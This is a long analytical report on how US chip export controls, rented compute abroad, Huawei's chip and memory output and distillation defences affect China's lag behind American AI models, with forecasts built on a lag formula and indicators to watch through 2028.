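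China's lag in model capability grew while Chinese firms could still buy H800s, but had shrunk to about four months by January 2025, more than a year after they lost access to those chips. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the export rules. The first rule is very unlikely to have caused the early growth, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only five months after it, and no Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 until May 2024.

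### From chips to models

The ban on the H800 took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. DeepSeek released V3 13 months later, in December 2024, but it could have bought its 2,048 H800s legally before the ban. During those 13 months, it had to install the chips, train earlier models, test its ideas on smaller runs and complete a 57-day final run. V3 and R1 are therefore evidence that the October 2022 rule left DeepSeek with enough chips. They provide very little evidence about the effect of the October 2023 rule, although many people judged export controls in general by R1.

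A lab also keeps its existing chips after a sales ban. DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-generation chips in May 2026, ten times the number it used for V3. With that stock it could in principle have done a final training run ten times as large as V3's. The largest runs worldwide grow about fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months, so DeepSeek could have kept pace for that long. Its real margin was smaller, because it also needed chips for experiments and users, and it may have bought some of its stock after the ban.

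The expected effects are also small. By the lag formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving a country's compute adds only about three months to its lag. Rented chips make up 37% of China's total compute by ChinaTalk's estimate and nearly a quarter by the Institute for Progress's, so losing all of them would add about two months by the first estimate and just over one by the second. Effects this small would be hard to see, because Epoch's measure of the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, mostly due to the timing of model releases. The lag would change visibly only if the loss fell heavily on the leading Chinese lab. If that lab lost four-fifths of its compute, its lag would grow by about seven months.

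### April 2025: abroad or at home

One way Chinese labs responded to the H20 restriction was to train models abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that training in foreign data centres rose steadily after April, with Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies involved. They legally leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have closed this route, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.

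DeepSeek kept its training in China, where officials urged it to use Huawei's chips. It had planned to release its R2 model in May 2025. According to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, which relies on a Financial Times report, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. By August, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked among the best open models, while visits to DeepSeek's chatbot site had fallen by almost 40% since February.

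DeepSeek thus lost ground to Chinese rivals, but China's lag behind the US barely changed. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 ECI points of GPT-5 almost six months after GPT-5's release, and Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind in April 2026. This suggests that renting compute abroad replaced much of what the restriction took away. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's problems may have come more from Beijing's preference for Huawei than from Washington's rule. Beijing also warned Chinese firms against buying H20s in August 2025, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), so it caused part of the shortage itself.

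### The H200s that hardly arrived

Only one change in the series expanded China's access to chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and a rule in January 2026 set the terms. Buyers need a licence, and the US government takes 25% on every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Ostrovsky reports a Center for a New American Security estimate that the rule could give China up to 890,000 H200s, more than twice as many chips as Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026. At one H100e each, they would have almost tripled China's legal purchases since 2020.

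Chinese customs officers initially turned the chips away. In the spring, ChinaTalk left the orders out of its count because nobody had confirmed them. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported in December 2026 that China had in effect blocked the H200 to push companies towards domestic chips, and that a large number were said to be sitting in Hong Kong. The loosening was therefore a weak test of how access to chips affects the capability gap. The lag formula suggests that all 890,000 chips would have shortened the lag by a little over a month if they had arrived.

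### The rule on rented chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

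V3's final run took about 2.8 million H800-hours. H800s count the same as H100s, so 750 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. A run the size of Kimi K3's, with about eight times the compute, would take them more than three years. Splitting a run between connected sites does not help, because the rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together. Small experiments on separate sites still seem possible, and many useful experiments need only a few chips, so the rule restricts large final runs most.

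The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It covers suppliers who use remote access to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case. Nvidia went further than the rule required and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to supply ByteDance, could suffer as a result. Some of its bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit.

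This rule can take away chips that labs are already using, whereas earlier rules only stopped new purchases, so its effects should appear sooner. A lab could lose its cluster in February, partway through a training run.

### What the November 2026 reports establish

Most of the news about delays comes from one Reuters story of 26 November, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, according to two people familiar with the matter. The model would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November and built on an existing base model. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into the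 first quarter of 2027 or later.

Z.ai was already late when the rule was a week old, and at least part of the delay had another cause. Z.ai hoped to finish training by the end of the year, which also suggests that the November date had been ambitious. Any effect of the rule on GLM-5.5 is still a forecast by an anonymous source.

Moonshot's case is also a forecast. The company rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, according to a person who knows its operations. If it lost all of that compute, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and chips available in China could not make up for the loss. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and the source expects K4 around the middle of 2027.

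A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is no further behind when it comes out. If every Moonshot flagship matched five-month-old American models at release, a six-month interval would produce a lag that averages eight months and peaks at 11, while a twelve-month interval would produce an average of 11 and a peak of 17. Releases by other Chinese labs, or smaller updates from Moonshot, would lower the peaks.

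Moonshot has also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the market price of about $7.19 an hour for a B300, $150 million would buy roughly 21 million chip-hours, equivalent to 52 million H100-hours. At V3's rate of compute per chip-hour, that is enough for a little over two runs the size of K3's. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the new rule applies there too, so it would need a licence or a cluster below the threshold.

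The second important report is Bloomberg's *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, carried by The Business Times. In it, Ronit Jain, the head of the startup Liquid Compute, says that Asian operators who had counted on Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to Americans. His company's index shows the rental price of a B300 falling 7% from $7.72 an hour at the end of October. But Jain also says that prices had begun to fall during October, before BIS announced the rule, and they were still 58% higher than a year earlier, so the drop is weak evidence of how much compute Chinese firms lost. Jain's account of idle capacity is more direct evidence, although he named no companies and his startup is building an exchange for trading compute.

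Chinese companies have said some of this in public. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly in the coming year and not return to its previous pace until 2028. These statements deserve more weight than anonymous ones because listed companies are accountable to investors for them, but managers can also use them to excuse disappointing results. Both companies, like ByteDance, probably hold large stocks of Nvidia chips that will reduce the effect.

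Smaller labs are more vulnerable because they lose money and need to release new models regularly to attract investors. Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little so far, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### Is the gap widening?

The best Chinese score on Artificial Analysis's index was 12 points behind the American leader in October 2026 and 18 points behind in late November. The new rule cannot have caused any of this, because Moonshot finished Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top-scoring Chinese model, before the rule existed. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released a stronger model, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models. Restrictions from 2023 and 2025 could have contributed, but the scores alone can't show whether they did. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow from 3–6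 months to about nine months if distillation becomes harder, but it doesn't explain how it reached that estimate.

Limits on distillation and on chips began to affect Chinese labs at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests one way to do so in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects distillation limits to slow the updates between flagships first, because those updates depend on post-training. He expects the loss of rented chips to slow the large pre-training runs behind the flagships later. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it released an update on time and partly blamed distillation safeguards for its late flagship.

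Chinese laboratory heads have changed their minds too often to settle the question. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. In June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Five months later, his company's flagship model was late. In May, while Liang Wenfeng was raising money to buy chips, he told DeepSeek's investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind and wanted to narrow the gap to three to six months, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*.

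### Failure or slow success

People who think the controls have failed point to Chinese models that nearly caught up despite them. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports analysts' view that K3 showed the limits of chip controls. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly measured other capabilities. On the hardest cyber test, the American and British institutes found K3 far behind, so K3 does not refute Amodei's estimate. Chinese models also never reached full parity, since the lag Epoch measured never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025.

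Chris McGuire gives the opposite reading in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). He credits the controls with helping to produce an American lead of about seven months. He attributes China's remaining success to loopholes, citing officials' claims that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. He also notes that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve V4 widely. He argues that closing the loopholes would produce a lead measured in years.

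The last claim would require a much larger compute gap than cutting off smuggled and rented chips would produce. China's legally purchased and domestically made chips come to about 1.36 million of the world's 20 million H100e, so without smuggled and rented chips the compute ratio would rise from about six to one to about 14 to one. Under the lag formula, the lead would grow from eight months to a little under 12. A two-year lead would require a ratio of about 225 to one. McGuire also wants tighter limits on access to American models and chipmaking tools, either of which could lengthen the lead over time. The lead would also be longer if better methods spread to China more slowly than the formula assumes.

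His case that the controls already work is also hard to test, because any Chinese success can be attributed to a loophole. The United States led before October 2022, and nobody knows what the lag would have been without the rules. The rules may also have effects that the lag doesn't measure. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* reports that the controls dissuaded many Chinese companies from attempting frontier models, which would leave China with fewer chances of a breakthrough even if its best lab kept up.

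The November 2026 rule could be a better test than earlier rules because it affects Chinese labs unequally. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. If rented chips mattered, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek during 2027. If the limits on distillation matter more, Z.ai should suffer too. Moonshot complicates this comparison. It has reportedly switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, and CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful a US China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that BIS is investigating whether the company has used American chips illegally. If it has, its access to compute may depend less on the rules than Triolo's comparison assumes.

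## Projections: whether US scaling will widen the capability gap

Most supply forecasts show the compute gap widening over the next two years. Forecasters agree much less on whether this will make Chinese models fall further behind, because the lag also depends on algorithms, imitation and, increasingly, AI systems that do research.

### Huawei's output to 2028

Chip supply is the easiest part to forecast, since factories take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's chips would provide the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch's intervals most favourable to Huawei, the share would be only 6%.

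Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks abroad before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable, while South Korean firms have shipped HBM3 since 2022. As a result, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that CXMT probably supplies, and the other 510,000 depend on foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers.

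If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch's median forecast is that it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would barely grow in two years and Nvidia's would roughly quadruple. Epoch splits the gap into two factors, comparing Nvidia with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
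| Amount of usable HBM | 73x | 11x |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7x | 9x |
| Total compute output | About 200x | About 100x |

The 2026 ratio is much higher than the overall ratio of about 25 because it leaves out the five-sixths of Huawei's chips that use other memory. Chinese memory supply improves quickly in this forecast, mainly because the research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Over the same period, Huawei's processors fall further behind Nvidia's. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Nvidia is also putting more silicon into each package. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch expects the ratio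 to reach 17.5 in 2027.

The forecast that Huawei's output will be 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 excludes chips with slower memory and chips made with smuggled HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, at about half an H100e each, that figure would rise to about 1.4%. Even smuggling ten times the Chinese supply of HBM, at a cost of over $40 billion, would raise it only to about 11%. Huawei does somewhat better on memory speed, which matters most for serving users. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

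In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire reached estimates similar to Epoch's by multiplying assumed chip counts by the speeds on each company's published roadmap. In his middle estimate, Huawei produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Doubling Huawei's chip count raised these figures to 4% and 2%. The agreement with Epoch is only moderate support, since both analyses use the same roadmaps and McGuire was arguing for keeping the export controls.

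Two other forecasts differ on how much China will rely on foreign chips, perhaps because they measure different things. Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, projects that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Both can be right if UBS counts new chips sold in China and 80,000 Hours counts all the compute in use, including rented chips. Domestic chipmakers could also reach a 90% share while still producing few chips, if foreign supply fell sharply.

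### H200 sales and new US sites

In the near term, a change of policy could add more to China's compute supply than new factories can. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, the country would gain more compute that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Adding those chips to ChinaTalk's median of 2.8 million H100e for all Chinese developers would roughly double the total and, by the lag formula, shorten the lag by about three months. The Center for a New American Security estimated far fewer chips, 890,000, and Beijing kept nearly all of the chips out. Beijing could still let them in, as long as Washington keeps approving the sales.

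Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that leading American labs would soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. A single site with a million GB300s would have the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's median estimate for all of China. McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies would outspend their Chinese rivals nine to one by 2027, up from seven to one in late 2025.

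Spending ratios understate the US lead in new arithmetic capacity. Epoch estimates that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic performance in Nvidia's B300 as in Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A nine-to-one spending ratio would therefore mean a ratio of about 30 to one in arithmetic capacity if all the Chinese money went to Huawei's chips. However, the Ascend's price is a guess, and the two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

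### What the lag formula predicts

With g, the yearly growth of the American frontier's effective compute, at 15, the lag formula gives about ten months for a tenfold ratio of effective compute. A fortyfold ratio gives

12 × log 40 / log 15 = 16.3 months.

A fourfold increase in the ratio thus adds about six months. Epoch's forecasts imply that the ratio of annual output will grow by that much, from 25:1 in 2026 to 100:1 in 2028. Total stocks change more slowly, so the ratio of compute that labs actually use would take longer to grow that much.

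Suppose instead that American compute grows fivefold a year, Chinese compute grows threefold, and algorithms improve equally fast in both countries. The ratio then grows by 5/3 a year, and the lag by

12 × log(5/3) / log 15 = 2.3 months a year.

At that rate it would take 2.7 years for a tenfold ratio to become fortyfold.

Threefold growth in a year is optimistic for China's total stock, since it would require adding 5.6 million H100e, over six times Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers will probably add about 1.1 million, which would make the stock 1.4 times as large if rented and smuggled compute stayed constant. The world's stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At these rates, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year and the lag by just under three months a year. A leading lab's training runs can grow faster than its country's stock for a while,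 but only by using a larger share of it.

The next table varies the Chinese growth rates and holds the American ones at fivefold for compute and threefold for efficiency.

| Growth of Chinese compute | Growth of Chinese efficiency | Change in the lag per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | None |
| 3x | 4x | +1 month |
| 3x | 3x | +2.3 months |
| 2x | 3x | +4.1 months |
| 3x | 2x | +4.1 months |

The projection depends most on the assumption that algorithms improve equally fast in both countries. A shortfall in efficiency has the same effect as an equal shortfall in chips, but outsiders can count chips and cannot observe how quickly new methods reach Chinese labs. If efficiency improved fivefold a year in China and threefold in the United States, the difference would fully offset China's slower chip growth. The overall pace of algorithmic progress matters much less. If efficiency improved sixfold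 a year in both countries, the lag would grow by 1.8 months a year, close to the original 2.3.

### AI systems that do research

The argument that US labs will progress faster rests largely on the use of AI to do AI research. A lab with ten times the compute can run ten times as many automated researchers and give each the same number of experiments. If these systems speed up the discovery of better algorithms, extra chips raise effective compute through both larger training runs and better methods. Epoch's April article called this a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

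Evidence from 2026 suggests the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but these estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed.

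Even at face value, Anthropic's figure implies a modest speed-up. If the 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would move about 1.35 times as fast. Algorithms that had improved threefold a year would then improve about 4.4-fold. If none of the extra gain reached China, the lag would eventually grow by about 3.5 months a year instead of 2.3. In practice, the 26% does take time, and many experiments cannot run faster however quickly an AI writes the code.

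The usual measure of the lag could fail to show a large speed-up in American progress for about a year. Suppose American algorithms begin to improve ninefold a year, while Chinese algorithms still improve threefold and Chinese compute also grows threefold. After one year, a tenfold American advantage in compute and algorithms combined has become fiftyfold. At 12 ECI points per tenfold, the score gap has grown from 12 to 20 points, compared with about 15 without the speed-up. The lag is 12.5 months in both cases. It is counted back to when American models had the current Chinese score, and Chinese models have only just reached the level American ones had when the speed-up began.

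The lag that matters to the blogger scaling01 is the time one country takes to develop the capabilities another already has. In the example, Chinese labs would need about 21 months to match the American models of that date, compared with 15 months without the speed-up. Nobody can measure this forward-looking lag until Chinese labs have caught up, so the score gap on hard tests would give the earliest warning.

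### Reasons to expect a wider gap

Reinforcement learning now takes up a much larger share of compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that post-training will rise from an estimated 5% or so of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. With post-training at 55%, a tenfold increase in it would multiply a lab's total compute about sixfold, far more than it would have for DeepSeek's R1, so a lab with few chips has a harder time keeping up.

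The US lead may already be wider than tests of released models show. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured seven-month lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly. The two-month figure is one analyst's guess. Unreleased models matter more if AI systems speed up research, because their owners can use them to build the next ones.

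American labs have also begun to make distillation harder. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that outsiders harvest by 90–99%, at a cost of perhaps 5–7% of its revenue. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before the company's changes and in under 1% afterwards. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the capability gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American ones at all, but this figure builds on the Institute for Progress's estimate, so it is not independent evidence.

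Ending distillation would raise the lag once, by about six months, while China's slower growth in compute would raise it every year. By the lag formula, if compute grew threefold a year in China and fivefold a year in the United States, the slower growth would add about as much to the lag after three years as ending distillation would.

### Reasons to expect a steady gap

Because of diminishing returns, a large lead requires a very large compute advantage. With g at 15, the lag would grow from 10 months to 22 only if the compute ratio rose fifteenfold, from 10 to 150. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts a tenfold compute lead into one to two years. The formula gives a lag in that range, 17 months, if only compute grows, but the post's conversion leaves out algorithmic progress.

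A shortage of electricity could slow the American build-out of data centres, and China generates about twice as much power as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks American power supply will not be a big obstacle by 2027–28. If power did limit American compute growth to threefold a year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would stop growing and the score gap would stay the same. China's lag would still grow from 10 months to between 12 and 13, because American models would improve less each month.

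Safety pauses could slow American labs too. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause shortens a lead by at most its own length, so a two-week pause hardly matters, especially if other American labs keep training. A six-month pause by all American labs could erase most of a seven-month lead.

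ChinaTalk argues that even a deliberate American slowdown would probably leave the United States ahead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from and large cuts in compute would shorten the US lead only slightly. By the lag formula, halving American compute would shorten it by about three months. The argument is strongest for delays in releasing models, which would slow Chinese labs without affecting American research. It is weaker for limits on research, because Chinese labs would keep learning from models already public while the frontier advanced more slowly.

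Chinese firms may also be able to keep imitating American models despite the new defences. Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times. A 90% cut would leave more than 18 million, slightly above the total in Anthropic's accusation of February 2026. ChinaTalk says a lab can hide a model's reasoning but not the actions it takes on a customer's computer, such as editing files and running tests, so programming skill remains easy to copy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from the Chinese one. Defences therefore have to stop nearly every large campaign to be fully effective.

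The gap between US and Chinese chip production could be widest around 2028 and narrow somewhat afterwards. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch assumes that Chinese memory makers start two million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, 12 to 18 times its forecast for 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled every year after 2028, it would reach about 400 million, and Huawei would make 3% to 4.5% as much.

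Huawei plans to stack two layers of transistors in one chip, a method it calls LogicFolding. This could let it match the density of more advanced processes without the machines it cannot buy. It plans to use the method in phone chips in 2026 and in an Ascend chip in 2030, and aims by 2031 to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, far ahead of SMIC's current one. Large AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips because a single defect can ruin a whole die. Epoch calculates that at the same defect rate, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of the largest AI dies. China has a strong packaging industry, though, and most of the bonding tools it needs are outside US export controls. Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers in 2028, two years before Huawei's Ascend chip, so the method would probably narrow Nvidia's lead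 but not eliminate it.

### Forecasts with dates

Chinese researchers have made some of the more pessimistic forecasts. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, speakers put the odds of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and one said even that might be "highly optimistic", according to eWeek. These low odds are compatible with either a steady or a growing lag, since a follower can stay six months behind indefinitely.

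An Epoch author wrote in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. He expected export controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production to keep it open, and saw some reasons for it to grow. He was less sure about later years, because China's chance of catching up in chipmaking rises with time. According to Astral Codex Ten, China plans to catch up in chips in about ten years. The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if the path to very powerful AI lasts into the 2030s.

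Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. By the lag formula with g at 15, a 12-month lead needs an effective compute ratio of 15 to one, which is close to the Institute for Progress's current estimate of the training compute ratio. A 24-month lead would also require American algorithms to pull ahead. Anthropic sells the models that Chinese labs copy, and it made this forecast while arguing for the policies that the forecast assumes.

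Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the shrinking gap between US and Chinese models casts doubt on whether the US can keep its lead in the long term. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports his 5 October calculation that the gap had fallen from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. The 3% gap is between LiveBench scores of 81.1 and 83.4. Within weeks, the revised Artificial Analysis index showed a far wider gap for the same DeepSeek model, so Lea's trend is weak evidence that China is nearing parity.

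Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (September 2026). Her description fits a market in which one release can change the rankings, but it leaves open whether the average lag will grow.

### Observations that would favour each side

One test of whether the capability gap is widening is when a Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5, the leading American model of June 2026. If the lag stays at its average of seven months, that should happen around January 2027, close to Elon Musk's prediction. If Chinese compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year and the gap is now tenfold, it should happen in mid-2027.

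| What to watch | Favours a wider gap | Favours a steady or narrower gap |
|---|---|---|
| First Chinese model to match Claude Fable 5 on hard tests | Mid-2027 or later | Around January 2027 |
| Chinese HBM | CXMT's usable share stays near a fifth | Huawei makes far more than 240,000 chips a year with Chinese HBM |
| H200 chips | Beijing keeps them out | Several hundred thousand enter China |
| Score gap on tests far from saturation | Grows well beyond 8 ECI points | Stays near 8 points |
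| Distillation defences | Updates to Chinese models slow down soon after the defences tighten | Updates keep their usual pace |
| New American methods | Chinese labs need a year or more to reproduce them | Chinese labs reproduce them within months, as they did with o1 |
| American training runs | Keep growing about fivefold a year | Stall for lack of power or during long pauses |
| Huawei's stacked AI chip | Slips past 2030 or has very low yields | Ships in volume in 2030 |

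No single row is decisive, and several could change together for reasons unrelated to chips. If Chinese labs are late to match Fable 5, the cause could be one failed training run at Moonshot. Delays at several Chinese labs, longer at the labs that lost more rented compute, would be much stronger evidence that the compute gap had begun to affect capability.
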